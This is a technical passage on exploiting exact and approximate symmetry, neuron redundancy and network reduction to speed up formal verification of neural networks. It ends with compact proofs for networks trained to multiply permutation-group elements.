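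All of these methods give the same verdict as a full search. They work because a protocol breaks its symmetry only at particular transitions, which a tool can list or analyze. In a trained network, nearly every weight differs slightly from its symmetric value, so the output deviates slightly at almost every input. If a network gives 0.731 for an image and 0.734 for its reflection, no representative reproduces both numbers, so a proof that checks only representatives needs a tolerance.

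### How much margin a representative needs

Suppose a classifier should be invariant under a group, and let ε bound how far any transformation can move any output score over the input set X. The margin at x is the score of the correct label minus the highest other score. When g transforms x, the correct label's score falls by at most ε and every other score rises by at most ε, so

margin(g·x) ≥ margin(x) − 2ε.

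If the margin at a representative is above 2ε, every input in its orbit gets the correct label. With ε = 0.3, a representative that scores 4.1 for "cat", the correct label, and 3.2 for "dog" has a margin of 0.9. The margin elsewhere in the orbit is then at least 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, so every input in the orbit is classified as "cat" if there are no other labels.

The same argument gives an approximate quotient theorem. Let X, Y and D be as in the exact version, and suppose every ρ(g) preserves distances between outputs. If Y contains every point within ε of f(y), for every y in D, then the network meets the specification on all of X. To see why, write any x in X as h·y with y in D. Then f(x) lies within ε of ρ(h)f(y). Because ρ(h) preserves distances and maps Y to itself, Y contains every point within ε of ρ(h)f(y), including f(x).

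Unlike the exact theorem, this one holds in only one direction. A representative with a negative margin is still a real counterexample. But if the margin lies between 0 and 2ε, the theorem doesn't determine whether the rest of the orbit is safe, so the verifier has to check the other members directly.

The 2ε tolerance probably removes much of the saving where it would matter most. Branch and bound finishes quickly where margins are wide and makes most of its splits where they are narrow, which is where the tolerance is most likely to be too large. Training on mirrored images alone left Bökman and Kahl's networks with an average error of 28 per cent, and a verifier could settle few orbits with a worst-case ε of about that size. Their added penalty for unequal outputs leaves more room within the margins.

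### A nearly symmetric example

Changing one weight breaks the symmetry of the small network that computes the distance between two numbers:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(1.02x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

On the unit square, swapping the inputs changes the output by at most ε = 0.02. The change is largest between (1, 0), where f = 1.02, and (0, 1), where f = 1.

Let D be the half of the square where x₁ ≥ x₂. The first ReLU is active there and the second is inactive, so f = 1.02x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.02. The verifier does not need to split on either ReLU. Because the specification limits a single output, the tolerance is ε instead of 2ε. Adding it to the bound on D gives f ≤ 1.04 on the whole square. The verifier cannot prove f ≤ 1.03 this way, although that bound also holds.

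Checking the other half directly would prove it with one more case. On that half, x₂ − x₁ is at most 1 and 1.02x₁ − x₂ is at most 0.02, so f ≤ 1.02. Using the symmetry here avoids one of the two cases but loosens the bound by 0.02.

A signed bound would avoid the loss. Moving a point from D to the other half never increases the output of this network, so a verifier that proved this could conclude f ≤ 1.02 from D alone. But the proof would require comparing two copies of the network, which usually takes more work than checking the second case.

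### How errors grow over generators and layers

For an exactly symmetric network, it is enough to check a few transformations that generate the group. With approximate symmetry, the errors of the generators add up. Suppose a and b have errors of at most ε_a and ε_b on X. Then

|f(ab·x) − ρ(ab)f(x)| ≤ |f(a·(b·x)) − ρ(a)f(b·x)| + |ρ(a)f(b·x) − ρ(a)ρ(b)f(x)| ≤ ε_a + ε_b.

The last step requires ρ(a) to preserve distances. If ρ(a) could double them, the error of b would count twice.

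If a quarter-turn has error ε, a half-turn has error at most 2ε. A three-quarter turn has error at most ε, because it is the inverse of a quarter-turn and inverses have equal errors. The error bounds can be much larger for large groups. Nine swaps of neighbours generate all the orderings of ten objects, but reversing the list takes 45 such swaps, so a representative would need a margin above 90ε. The verifier could instead bound the error of swapping each of the 45 pairs of objects. Any reordering then takes at most nine swaps, which lowers the required margin to 18ε, but the verifier needs five times as many proofs.

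For rotations, the error is at most the angle times the largest size of the Lie derivative on X. If that size is 0.1 per radian, the error for a half-turn is at most about 0.31.

Errors can also grow from layer to layer. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the first layer has error ε₁ and the second has error ε₂ and Lipschitz constant L₂, their combined error is at most L₂ε₁ + ε₂. *VN-Transformer* (Assaad, Downey and colleagues, 2022) proves the general rule, in which each further layer multiplies the error so far by its Lipschitz constant and adds its own error. If every layer has an error of 0.01 and a Lipschitz constant of 2, the total error is at most 0.07 after three layers and at most 10.23 after ten.

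The real error may be much smaller. Gruver and colleagues note that the layers' errors can partly cancel, so their sizes need not add up to the size of the total error.

The verifier can bound a linear layer's equivariance error using its weight matrix W. Averaging W over the group gives an exactly equivariant matrix P(W). If the transformations preserve lengths, the layer's error at an input x is at most 2‖W − P(W)‖·‖x‖. Berndt and Stühmer (2026), in *Approximate Equivariance via Projection-Based Regularisation*, use the distance between W and P(W) as a training penalty. They prove that a network's equivariance error, averaged over inputs, is at most a constant times the sum of these distances over its layers. Such a bound is attractive for verification because it requires no search. But the constant depends on how much each layer can stretch distances, so the bound is likely to be too loose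 for a deep network.

In control theory, two systems are approximately bisimilar if their outputs stay within a fixed distance as they take matching steps. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (2021) applies this idea to groups of similar neurons. Its error bound also multiplies the previous layer's error and adds a new term. Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, apply the idea to whole networks. They bound the distance between the outputs of a network and a compressed version of it, and use this bound to verify ACAS Xu networks faster. The approximate quotient theorem takes the same approach, with f(g·x) and ρ(g)f(x) as the two systems and ε as the distance between them.

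### Networks with deliberately relaxed symmetry

Some designers make their networks slightly asymmetric on purpose. Assaad and colleagues built a transformer for point clouds whose features rotate with the input. An exactly equivariant layer cannot add a constant vector, because the constant would not rotate. Without constants, training was numerically unstable for points close to the origin. So they added a vector of length 10⁻⁶ to each channel, and accuracy on three-dimensional shapes rose from 88.5 to 90.8 per cent.

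A layer with C output channels then has an error of at most 2 · 10⁻⁶ · √C, or about 0.00003 for 256 channels. This bound holds for every input, because it depends only on the length of the added vectors. Bounding the error of the whole network also requires the Lipschitz constants of the later layers, and Assaad and colleagues had not determined these for the attention layers or their version of ReLU.

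*Learning (Approximately) Equivariant Networks via Constrained Optimization* (2025) adds to each equivariant layer an unconstrained layer multiplied by a small factor γ. If γ is the same in all L layers, its bound on the distance between this network's output and that of the exactly equivariant network with γ = 0 becomes

((1 + γ)ᴸ − 1) · B · Mᴸ⁻¹ · ‖x‖,

where M limits how much the equivariant layers stretch distances and B limits the size of the unconstrained parts. With ten layers and γ = 0.01, this is about 0.1 · B‖x‖ if M = 1 but about 54 · B‖x‖ if M = 2. A small γ therefore helps a verifier only if the layers hardly stretch distances. *Approximately Equivariant Neural Processes* (2024) breaks the symmetry through extra fixed inputs instead, and setting these to zero restores it.

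Relaxing symmetry can help when real data may not be perfectly symmetric, but it can also help when the task is exactly symmetric. Xie and Smidt (2025), in *A Tale of Two Symmetries*, prove that symmetry constraints can create extra minima where training gets stuck, and show in small experiments that removing the constraints sometimes solves the problem. The networks they found this way were symmetric under a different permutation of the hidden neurons from the one the designer had imposed. A tool that searches trained weights for symmetry should therefore not assume that the designer's permutation is the right one.

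Xie and Smidt also describe an earlier method that adds unconstrained terms during training and removes them at the end. This method suits verification best because the finished network is exactly equivariant and needs no tolerance.

### What networks learn from augmented data

Many recent networks have no built-in symmetry and learn it from transformed copies of the training data. In *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025) studied this in networks that model molecules and have 1 million to 400 million parameters. They rotated each molecule in many ways, undid the rotation on each prediction, and measured how much the predictions varied. This variation accounted for at most 2 per cent of the squared error on held-out data after 1,000 to 10,000 training steps. In a network that predicts forces on atoms, this share fell to 0.1 per cent.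 The exception was a 60-million-parameter protein model, in which the share later rose again, to about 6 per cent at one stage of the generation process.

These percentages refer to squared errors, so they make the deviations look smaller than they are. A share of 2 per cent means rotation typically shifts a prediction from its average by about 14 per cent of the network's typical error, because √0.02 ≈ 0.14. For a share of 0.1 per cent, the shift is about 3 per cent. That is good for practical use, but an average does not bound ε.

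In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to classify point clouds with limited numbers of transformed copies. It learned translation, rotation and scaling from few copies. Combinations of these were harder to learn, and it learned angle-distorting transformations poorly even from many copies. Its attention patterns hardly changed when the input was rotated. The researchers attribute this to attention scores that depend on inner products between points, which rotations preserve. If the relevant weight matrix were an exact multiple of the identity, those scores would be exactly invariant, so a verifier could confirm this part of the symmetry from the weights.

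Networks can learn symmetry without augmentation. In *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026), the equivariance error of networks trained on turbulent flow fell as the training set grew, and fell more in the middle of the channel than near its walls. By contrast, *Are the Latent Representations of Foundation Models for Pathology Invariant to Rotation?* (2024) found that models for tissue images varied widely in their invariance to rotation, and that those trained on rotated images were more invariant.

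Researchers disagree about whether built-in symmetry still helps at large scale. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024) found that data augmentation largely makes up for the extra data that ordinary transformers need, but that equivariant transformers did better at every compute budget tested. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025), the advantage of built-in symmetry grew with scale. Shen and colleagues, however, argue that ordinary networks may reach lower error in the same computing time, because equivariant ones can be 10 to 100 times slower. This disagreement is about accuracy, but verification must cover the worst case, where the evidence is less encouraging. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) found that modern image networks still lack invariance to tiny, realistic shifts, in which part of the scene leaves one side of the picture and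 new scenery enters on the other.

### Verifying a symmetric replacement

Replacing a nearly symmetric network f with an exactly symmetric one avoids the need for a tolerance. Averaging f over a finite group produces such a network, f̄, without retraining, and often improves accuracy. *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics* (Zhou, Foit and colleagues, 2026) uses a known theorem that if the task and the data distribution are both symmetric, the expected squared error of f̄ is lower than that of f by exactly the mean squared distance between the two networks' outputs.

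In a pretrained network's grid simulation of a fluid full of self-propelled rods, averaging the predictions over the eight rotations and reflections of a square cut the error from 0.063 to 0.035 after one step and from 0.94 to 0.59 after ten. An error of 1 is roughly what always predicting the mean would give. For a shear flow, averaging gave no improvement, because the initial conditions break the symmetry even though the equations have it.

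Averaging gives exact symmetry only when it covers the whole group, which is impossible for continuous rotations because there are infinitely many. In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026), averaging over the 60 rotations of an icosahedron took 85 times as much computation as running the network once and still left an error of 0.012, compared with about 10⁻⁷ for a network with built-in symmetry.

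Canonicalisation avoids the extra copies of the network. If the system sorts the inputs of the two-ReLU example so that the larger comes first, its output is 1.02x₁ − x₂ on the whole square, where x₁ is the larger input. Checking this one case proves the limit of 1.03, which the tolerance method could not prove. But the proof only covers the system with sorting, so the deployed system must also sort its inputs.

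If the original network stays in use, the proof also needs a bound η on the distance between f and its replacement. Berndt and Stühmer prove that, for the averaged network, this distance is at least half the equivariance error and at most the full error. They measure both as averages over inputs, but the same argument works for the largest values. In the example, the averaged network never exceeds 1.01 and η = 0.01, so f ≤ 1.02. This bound equals the true maximum and again proves the limit of 1.03. The method requires verifying a network with four ReLUs instead of two and separately proving the bound η by comparing the two networks.

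I think replacement is better whenever the task is symmetric and the owner is free to change the network. It needs no bound on ε, and the original network may be less accurate than its replacement. The tolerance method is mainly useful for networks that nobody is allowed to change, and for tasks that are only roughly symmetric, such as driving, where a mirrored street scene has the traffic on the wrong side of the road.

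## Interchangeable and redundant neurons

The symmetries in the previous sections transform a network's inputs. There is also a symmetry among the hidden neurons: if we reorder the neurons in a layer and move their weights with them, the network still computes the same function. This resembles the symmetry between interchangeable processes in a protocol, but it doesn't make a trained network any easier to verify.

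### Reordering neurons gives a different network

Reordering the hidden neurons of a network that computes W₂·ReLU(W₁x) doesn't change its output for any input x, provided the weights are reordered to match. If P is a permutation matrix, replacing W₁ by PW₁ reorders the ReLUs, and replacing W₂ by W₂P⁻¹ undoes the change. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys many such transformations. In a ReLU network, for example, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number also leaves the function unchanged. An ACAS Xu network has six layers of 50 ReLUs, so reordering alone gives (50!)⁶, or about 10³⁸⁷, parameter lists for one function.

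The interchangeability of neurons matters when comparing or combining networks. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that separate training runs often learn essentially the same features but assign them to different neurons. Researchers therefore match up the neurons of two networks before averaging their weights.

An orbit of this group is a set of networks, but a verifier receives only one of the 10³⁸⁷ lists and has to check the cases of that single network. Reordering the neurons turns the case "ReLU 7 is active and ReLU 12 is inactive" into a case of a different network, so it never makes two cases of the same network equivalent.

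A permutation P can reduce the verifier's work only if it leaves the fixed network's weights unchanged, so that PW₁ = W₁ and W₂P⁻¹ = W₂. The first equation means that the neurons exchanged by P have identical incoming weights. If their biases are also equal, they give the same output for every input, so a verifier can merge them. Ten identical ReLUs, for example, can have only two combinations of phases instead of 1,024. Interchangeable processes, in contrast, can be in different states at the same time, so a model checker counts how many are in each state.

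Training rarely produces exact copies of a neuron, because neurons start with different random weights. Two neurons that started with identical incoming and outgoing weights would receive identical updates and stay identical.

### When the solver chooses what to relabel

Reordering does multiply the work when the weights of the interchangeable neurons are unknown. A solver searching for the weights of a small network that fits some data may find each solution once for every ordering of the hidden neurons. Requiring the neurons to be sorted by their first weight would remove most of these copies.

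The same problem arises in the molecule search by Zhang and colleagues, because the solver has to choose the atoms and bonds. If the molecule were given, the graph network would be equivalent to an ordinary network with fixed weights, and there would be nothing to relabel.

Let the atoms have numbers from 0 to N − 1, and let A_uv be 1 if atoms u and v are bonded and 0 otherwise. The solver may use only numberings that satisfy three rules:

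- Every atom except atom 0 has a bond to an atom with a smaller number.
- Atom 0 has the smallest code, where an atom's code is its list of 16 yes-or-no features read as a binary number.
- For every v from 1 to N − 2, Σ 2^(N−u−1)·A_uv ≥ Σ 2^(N−u−1)·A_u,v+1, where both sums run over all atoms u except v and v + 1.

Because the last rule uses powers of two, a bond to one atom counts for more than bonds to all higher-numbered atoms together. Atoms bonded to low-numbered atoms therefore get low numbers too. In a chain of four atoms with atom 0 at one end, the other three can be numbered in six ways, but the rule allows only the one that numbers them in order along the chain.

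Zhang and colleagues first counted the molecules that satisfied their chemical constraints, using limits taken from QM7, a dataset of molecules with up to seven non-hydrogen atoms. For five atoms, they found 67,020 solutions, many of them duplicates, with the first rule alone and 3,003 with all three rules. For six atoms, the count with the first rule alone did not finish in 48 hours, but with all three rules they found 50,951 solutions.

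They then optimised over trained networks with two graph layers and three ordinary layers. For each molecule size they ran five trained networks with ten random solver seeds each, making 50 runs, with a ten-hour limit per run. The table shows the QM7 results for the faster of their two encodings, with times averaged over the runs that finished.

| Atoms | First rule only: solved, time | All three rules: solved, time |
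|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50, 514 s | 50, 114 s |
| 5 | 50, 6,369 s | 50, 501 s |
| 6 | 10, 21,484 s | 47, 4,700 s |
| 7 | 0 | 49, 10,802 s |
| 8 | 0 | 12, 6,606 s |

For five atoms, the extra rules removed 96 per cent of the solutions and made the search about 13 times faster. For larger molecules, the times understate the gain because they exclude runs that reached the limit. The number of solutions still grows more than tenfold on average with each further atom. With all three rules, the solver did about as well on eight atoms as it had on six with the first rule alone, so symmetry breaking let it handle molecules about two atoms larger. Results were similar on a second collection, QM9, where the solver completed 29 of 50 runs for six atoms with the first rule alone and 29 for eight atoms with all three.

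### Bisimulation and lumping

For a fixed network, the closest analogue of the model checker's quotient merges neurons instead of states. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* defines this merging by dividing each hidden layer into groups. All neurons in a group must have the same activation function, the same bias and the same total incoming weight from each group in the previous layer. Inputs and outputs stay ungrouped.

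Neurons in a group then always have equal outputs. Suppose two neurons in one layer both output v. A neuron in the next layer that gives them weights 1 and 3 receives 4v from them, and so does a neuron that gives them weights 2 and 2. If the rest of their inputs match, these two neurons also have equal outputs. The quotient network has one neuron for each group and computes exactly the same function as the original. In this example, a single weight of 4 connects the two groups. No reordering of neurons turns the weights (1, 3) into (2, 2), so bisimulation can find redundancy that cannot be found through symmetry.

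If no layer contains two neurons with identical incoming weights and constants, the quotient is the original network, because equal totals from each group mean equal individual weights when every group has only one neuron.

The algorithm computes the quotient in polynomial time. It starts with all neurons of a layer in one group, separates those with different activation functions or constants, and then keeps splitting any group whose neurons receive different totals. The final groups are the largest possible. Model checkers have no polynomial-time guarantee for the orbit problem.

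*Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* reports no experiments and describes the reductions from exact bisimulation as limited. Its approximate version lets the totals and constants within a group differ by up to a tolerance, so there is no single best grouping. With a tolerance of 0.2, a neuron with incoming weight 1.0 can join one with weight 0.8 or one with weight 1.2, but all three cannot share a group.

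Ressi, Romanello and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks Reduction via Lumping*, arrived at a similar method from the theory of Markov chains, which are random processes that move between states. Lumping merges states of a chain while keeping certain results exact. In a network, it merges neurons and adjusts the remaining weights so that the output does not change, without data or retraining.

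Lumping also handles neurons whose incoming weights are proportional. Suppose one neuron computes a = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) and has an outgoing weight of 3, and another computes ReLU(2x₁ − 4x₂) and has an outgoing weight of 5. The second neuron always outputs 2a, so together they contribute 3a + 10a = 13a. We can delete the second and raise the first one's outgoing weight to 13. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues group the same kind of neurons into tie classes without changing the network.

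Ressi, Romanello and colleagues (2024), in *Compressing neural networks via formal methods*, acknowledge that the exact method places rigid constraints on the weights, so they also tested relaxed versions on networks that classify handwritten digits. The resulting networks only approximate the originals, so a verifier would need a bound on the error before using them.

### Removing ReLUs that never change phase

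Bisimulation and lumping use only the weights, so their result has to hold for every possible input. Verification also uses a given input set, and when that set is a small box, many more neurons are redundant. A ReLU is stable if it is always active or always inactive on the input set. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (Serra, Yu and colleagues, 2021) uses stable ReLUs to compress networks without changing their outputs on a given set. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023) applies the idea to networks before they are passed to a verifier.

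The method simply deletes the inactive ReLUs. The active ones only compute a linear map, so a few of them can do the work of many. In an example by Zhong and colleagues, a network has two inputs between −1 and 1, five hidden ReLUs and two outputs. One ReLU is always inactive, three are always active and one, with output u, is undecided. Substituting the linear formulas for the three active ReLUs gives

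y₁ = x₁ − x₂ + 1 − u and y₂ = 3x₁ + x₂ + 7 + u.

Two ReLUs, one for each output, can therefore replace the three active ones. The new ReLUs must also stay active. The expression 3x₁ + x₂ + 7 is never below 3, but x₁ − x₂ + 1 can fall to −1, so the method adds 1 to the latter before the ReLU and subtracts 1 afterwards. The network now has three hidden ReLUs instead of five and gives the same outputs on the whole input set.

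Any number of active ReLUs in a layer can be replaced by as many ReLUs as the next layer has neurons. The method works backwards from the last hidden layer, because the output layer is usually small and each reduced layer makes the one before it easier to reduce. Finding every stable ReLU is NP-hard, so Zhong and colleagues use fast bounds that miss some. Missing one leaves the reduced network larger than necessary but does not affect correctness.

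They tested the method on 12 image classifiers with about 30 robustness problems each, after removing problems with known counterexamples. The reduction cut the number of ReLUs by a factor of 10.6 on average and 95 in the best case. α,β-CROWN ran only 1.52 times as fast on average on the reduced networks, though it solved 11 more problems within the 300-second limit. The table shows some of the networks, with average times over the problems that α,β-CROWN solved both before and after the reduction.

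| Network | ReLUs before | ReLUs after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 1,536 | 992 | 100.5 s | 89.8 s |
| Digits, large convolutional | 48,064 | 3,251 | 43.3 s | 26.2 s |
| Small photographs, wide convolutional | 6,244 | 567 | 13.5 s | 11.8 s |
| Small photographs, residual (A) | 11,364 | 4,655 | 40.2 s | 30.0 s |
| 100 classes, medium residual | 55,460 | 2,395 | 23.0 s | 9.3 s |
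| 100 classes, large residual | 286,820 | 7,207 | 14.3 s | 5.7 s |

The gap probably exists mainly because branch and bound never splits on stable ReLUs. Removing them makes each bound faster to compute but leaves just as many undecided ReLUs to split on. Removing 91 per cent of the ReLUs in the wide convolutional network made verification only 14 per cent faster.

Zhong and colleagues give further reasons. Their method turns convolutional layers into fully connected ones, which can take longer to compute. The changed structure can also lead the verifier to choose different splits. The amount of computation α,β-CROWN needs for its bounds also depends less on the number of neurons than it does for some other tools. PRIMA, whose bounds quickly require more computation as layers widen, ran 1.99 times as fast on the reduced networks, and VeriNet ran 1.65 times as fast.

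### Merging neurons that are only nearly alike

Many neurons behave almost alike without being stable or exact copies of each other. Network compression methods merge such neurons. *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks* (2026) clusters neurons by their weights and keeps one representative of each cluster. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) merges two neurons if, on a batch of sampled inputs, their outputs are similar and their phases rarely differ. Neither test bounds the error over all inputs, so a proof about the smaller network does not carry over to the original.

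In *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, Ladner and Althoff (2023) merge similar neurons and track the error. Their method suits activation functions such as the sigmoid, which levels off at 0 for very negative inputs and at 1 for very positive ones. For a given image, many sigmoid neurons are saturated, with outputs close to 0 or 1 that barely change when the image changes slightly.

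The method reduces the network while verifying it:

1. Compute an interval for the output of each neuron in the next layer, using interval arithmetic.
2. Collect all neurons whose intervals lie within a tolerance δ of a common value, such as 0 or 1, in a bucket.
3. Delete the neurons in the bucket. For each neuron in the following layer, compute the range of what the deleted neurons could have contributed, and add this range to its constant, which becomes an interval.
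4. Carry the set of possible values through the smaller layer, and repeat from step 1.
5. If the resulting output set is too large to prove the specification, keep more neurons and start again. In the worst case this ends with the original network.

Suppose two saturated neurons have outputs between 0.98 and 1 and between 0.99 and 1, and a neuron in the next layer gives them weights 2 and −1. Their joint contribution lies between 2 · 0.98 − 1 = 0.96 and 2 · 1 − 0.99 = 1.01. The method deletes both neurons and adds the interval from 0.96 to 1.01 to the next-layer neuron's constant.

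The interval contains every value the deleted neurons could have produced, so the reduced network's output set contains every output of the original. If the reduced network meets the specification, the original does too. The converse can fail because the interval also allows combinations of values that never occur. The method no longer records, for example, that the deleted neurons' outputs depend on the same input as the remaining neurons.

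A larger δ removes more neurons but can make proofs fail. On a digit classifier with six layers of 200 sigmoid neurons, where each pixel could change by up to 0.005, a δ of 0.1 left 24 per cent of the neurons, and the verifier verified only 69 per cent of the images that it could verify with the full network. With a δ of 0.005, 42 per cent of the neurons remained and it verified all of those images. Ladner and Althoff automate the choice of δ by starting with a very small network and enlarging it only when the proof fails.

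On three digit-classification ReLU networks with two to six layers of 256 neurons, the method kept only 5 to 15 per cent of the neurons on average and still proved robustness for every image tested. Zhong and colleagues kept 65 per cent of the ReLUs in a network of the same shape, probably because their input boxes were larger.

Convolutional networks gain more because neighbouring pixels often have nearly the same value, so the method can merge them before they enter the network. For one digit classifier, this reduced the 784 inputs to 28 on average and the verification time from 4.59 to 0.78 seconds. These runs passed one set through the network without splitting it, so their time depends heavily on the number of neurons.

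A reduced network remains valid on every subset of the input set it was built for, so a verifier that repeatedly divides the input set can reuse the same network on every piece. Ladner and Althoff did this on an ACAS Xu problem. They reduced the network once, to 61 per cent of its neurons, which cut the verification time from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds. An earlier method had reduced ACAS Xu networks to ten neurons, but they note that its output sets had radii of up to 10¹⁷, too large to prove anything.

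Unlike removing stable ReLUs, merging can in principle also delete an undecided ReLU, which saves a split. This happens when the ReLU's output never exceeds δ, so that it falls into the bucket around 0. Such cases seem to be rare. On a ReLU network with six layers of 200 neurons and pixel changes of 0.005, raising δ from 0.0001 to 0.1 reduced the share of neurons that remained only from about 56 to 55 per cent. Nearly all of the deleted ReLUs were inactive on the whole input set, so a verifier would never have split on them.

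## An experiment: networks trained to multiply group elements

Ordinary training seldom produces weights that satisfy a symmetry equation exactly, but they can come close enough to shorten a proof. The most direct evidence comes from Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. They trained small networks to multiply elements of a group, worked out how the networks do it, and found that the method is nearly symmetric. For about half of the networks, they used this near-symmetry to prove high accuracy in a third of the time it takes to run every input.

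### Compact proofs

The approach comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network's weights into an algorithm that people can understand. A compact proof uses such an explanation to establish something about the network's performance with less computation than running the network on every input.

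The property is usually a lower bound on accuracy, such as "the network answers at least 95 per cent of inputs correctly". Unless the bound is 100 per cent, this is weaker than the specifications in earlier sections, which must hold for every input.

The proof consists of a program and a mathematical argument. The program computes a number from the weights, and the argument shows that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The length of the proof is roughly the program's running time. Useful proofs lie between two extremes. A program that always returns 0 gives a very short proof of a worthless bound, while one that runs the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but a very long proof.

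Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The transformers form a weighted average of the four numbers, giving each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it. The largest number therefore dominates the average, and the order of the inputs hardly matters.

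With this explanation, a proof needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), assuming the least favourable order. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation.

| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
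| Cubic | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Best sub-cubic | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than running every input and loses less than five percentage points. Making it another 16 times shorter loses 25 more points.

The bounds weaken because the weights never match the explanation exactly. The remaining differences look like noise, and unless we know how they combine, a proof must allow for the worst combination. Gross and colleagues call these compounding structureless errors and regard them as a key obstacle. The worst-case error can grow quickly from one component to the next even when the actual errors are small, much as equivariance errors do from layer to layer.

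### The task and its symmetry

Wu and colleagues' networks receive two elements x and y of a finite group G and must output their product xy. The main example is S₅, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects, where xy means "apply y, then x". There are 120² = 14,400 possible inputs. The training set was 40 per cent of that size, but the trained networks gave the correct product for essentially all inputs.

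Each network has one hidden layer of m = 128 ReLUs and gives every group element z the score

f(z | x, y) = c(z) + Σ uᵢ(z) · ReLU(lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)),

where the sum runs over the hidden neurons. Its answer is the element with the highest score. Neuron i is described by three lists of 120 numbers: lᵢ for the left input, rᵢ for the right input and uᵢ for the output.

Multiplying x on the left by a group element g and y on the right by an element h changes the correct answer from xy to gxyh. A network is bi-equivariant if, after any such change, it gives gzh the score it previously gave z. In such a network, the score of z depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when z = xy. The trained networks were close to bi-equivariant, although nothing in their architecture enforces this.

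This is the best possible case for the quotient theorem because all the inputs lie in one orbit. The pairs (g, h) form a group of 14,400 elements that can turn any input into any other. An exactly bi-equivariant network that is correct on one input is therefore correct on all of them.

### How the networks multiply

The networks turn permutations into movements of points. For example, five points can be evenly spaced on a sphere in four-dimensional space. Each permutation x of five objects then has a matrix ρ(x) that permutes the points in the same way, and multiplying the matrices of two permutations gives the matrix of the permutations' product. Wu and colleagues call a set of vectors a ρ-set if every matrix permutes the vectors in it. In networks trained on the permutations of four objects, they found a ρ-set in three dimensions whose points are the corners of a tetrahedron.

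A ρ-set circuit is a group of neurons that together compute

f(z | x, y) = −Σ bᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′ · ReLU(aᵀb − aᵀb′).

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of points b and b′ in the ρ-set, and a is a fixed vector. We can read aᵀb as the height of b in the direction of a. The ReLU gives a pair a positive weight only if b is higher than b′.

The case of three objects can be worked out by hand. The ρ-set is the corners of an equilateral triangle, each at distance 1 from the centre, so bᵀb′ is 1 if the corners coincide and −½ if they differ. Suppose the heights are 2, 1 and −3. The three pairs with b above b′ then have weights 1, 5 and 4.

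If z is the correct answer, ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹) is the identity and leaves every corner in place. Each weight is then multiplied by −½, and with the minus sign in front the score is (1 + 5 + 4)/2 = 5. If z differs from the correct answer by a swap of the two highest corners, the matrix moves the lower of them onto the higher. The weight 1 is then multiplied by 1 instead of −½, and the score is −1 + (5 + 4)/2 = 3.5. The other four wrong answers score −1 or −2.5, so the correct answer has the highest score by a margin of 1.5.

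The same reasoning works for any three different heights. Every wrong answer moves at least one corner to a higher position, which lowers the score. Wu and colleagues prove that the corresponding circuit for S₅ gives its highest score to the correct answer whatever a is.

In the network, each pair (b, b′) has its own neuron or small group of neurons. Replacing x by gx permutes the points, so the neurons for one pair do what the neurons for another pair did before. Transforming the input therefore permutes the hidden neurons, the pattern Bökman and Kahl looked for in mirror-symmetric image networks. Trained networks usually add up several ρ-set circuits and may include a simpler circuit that tracks whether a permutation is even or odd.

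This also explains an earlier puzzle about why networks trained on S₅ learn one of the two families of 4 × 4 matrices they could use much more often than the other. The smallest ρ-set has five points for the common family and ten for the rare one. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every ordered pair of points, so the common family takes 25 of the 128 available neurons and the rare one takes 100.

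### An explanation that gave no bound

Two earlier teams had studied these networks. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks multiply the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y), but did not explain how the ReLUs do this. In 2024, Stander and colleagues offered an explanation based on cosets. A coset is the set formed by multiplying every element of a subgroup by one fixed element. For example, the permutations that send object 1 to object 3 form a coset of 24 elements in S₅.

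Stander and colleagues observed that a neuron's input lists are nearly constant on cosets. In their account, each neuron is associated with one set of permutations, such as those that send object 1 to object 3. The neuron gives almost no output when xy belongs to the set. Otherwise, it lowers the scores of the set's members relative to those of other permutations. Many such neurons together rule out every wrong answer.

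This suggests that a verifier could shorten a proof by checking one element per coset. Wu and colleagues built such a verifier, but the accuracy it proved was 0 per cent for every network. The coset explanation does not specify how strongly a neuron responds when xy is outside its set, or exactly what its output weights are, so the verifier had to assume unfavourable values for these. The resulting error bounds were much larger than the margins.

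Stander and colleagues had tested the coset explanation by altering a network and observing the effect, and the explanation had seemed to pass. Wu and colleagues repeated these tests on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53. The coset explanation cannot apply to these networks, because that group has no subgroups besides the trivial one and itself. Yet every alteration changed performance in the same direction as in the original tests. For example, reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it almost unchanged. The tests therefore could not distinguish the coset mechanism from a different one.

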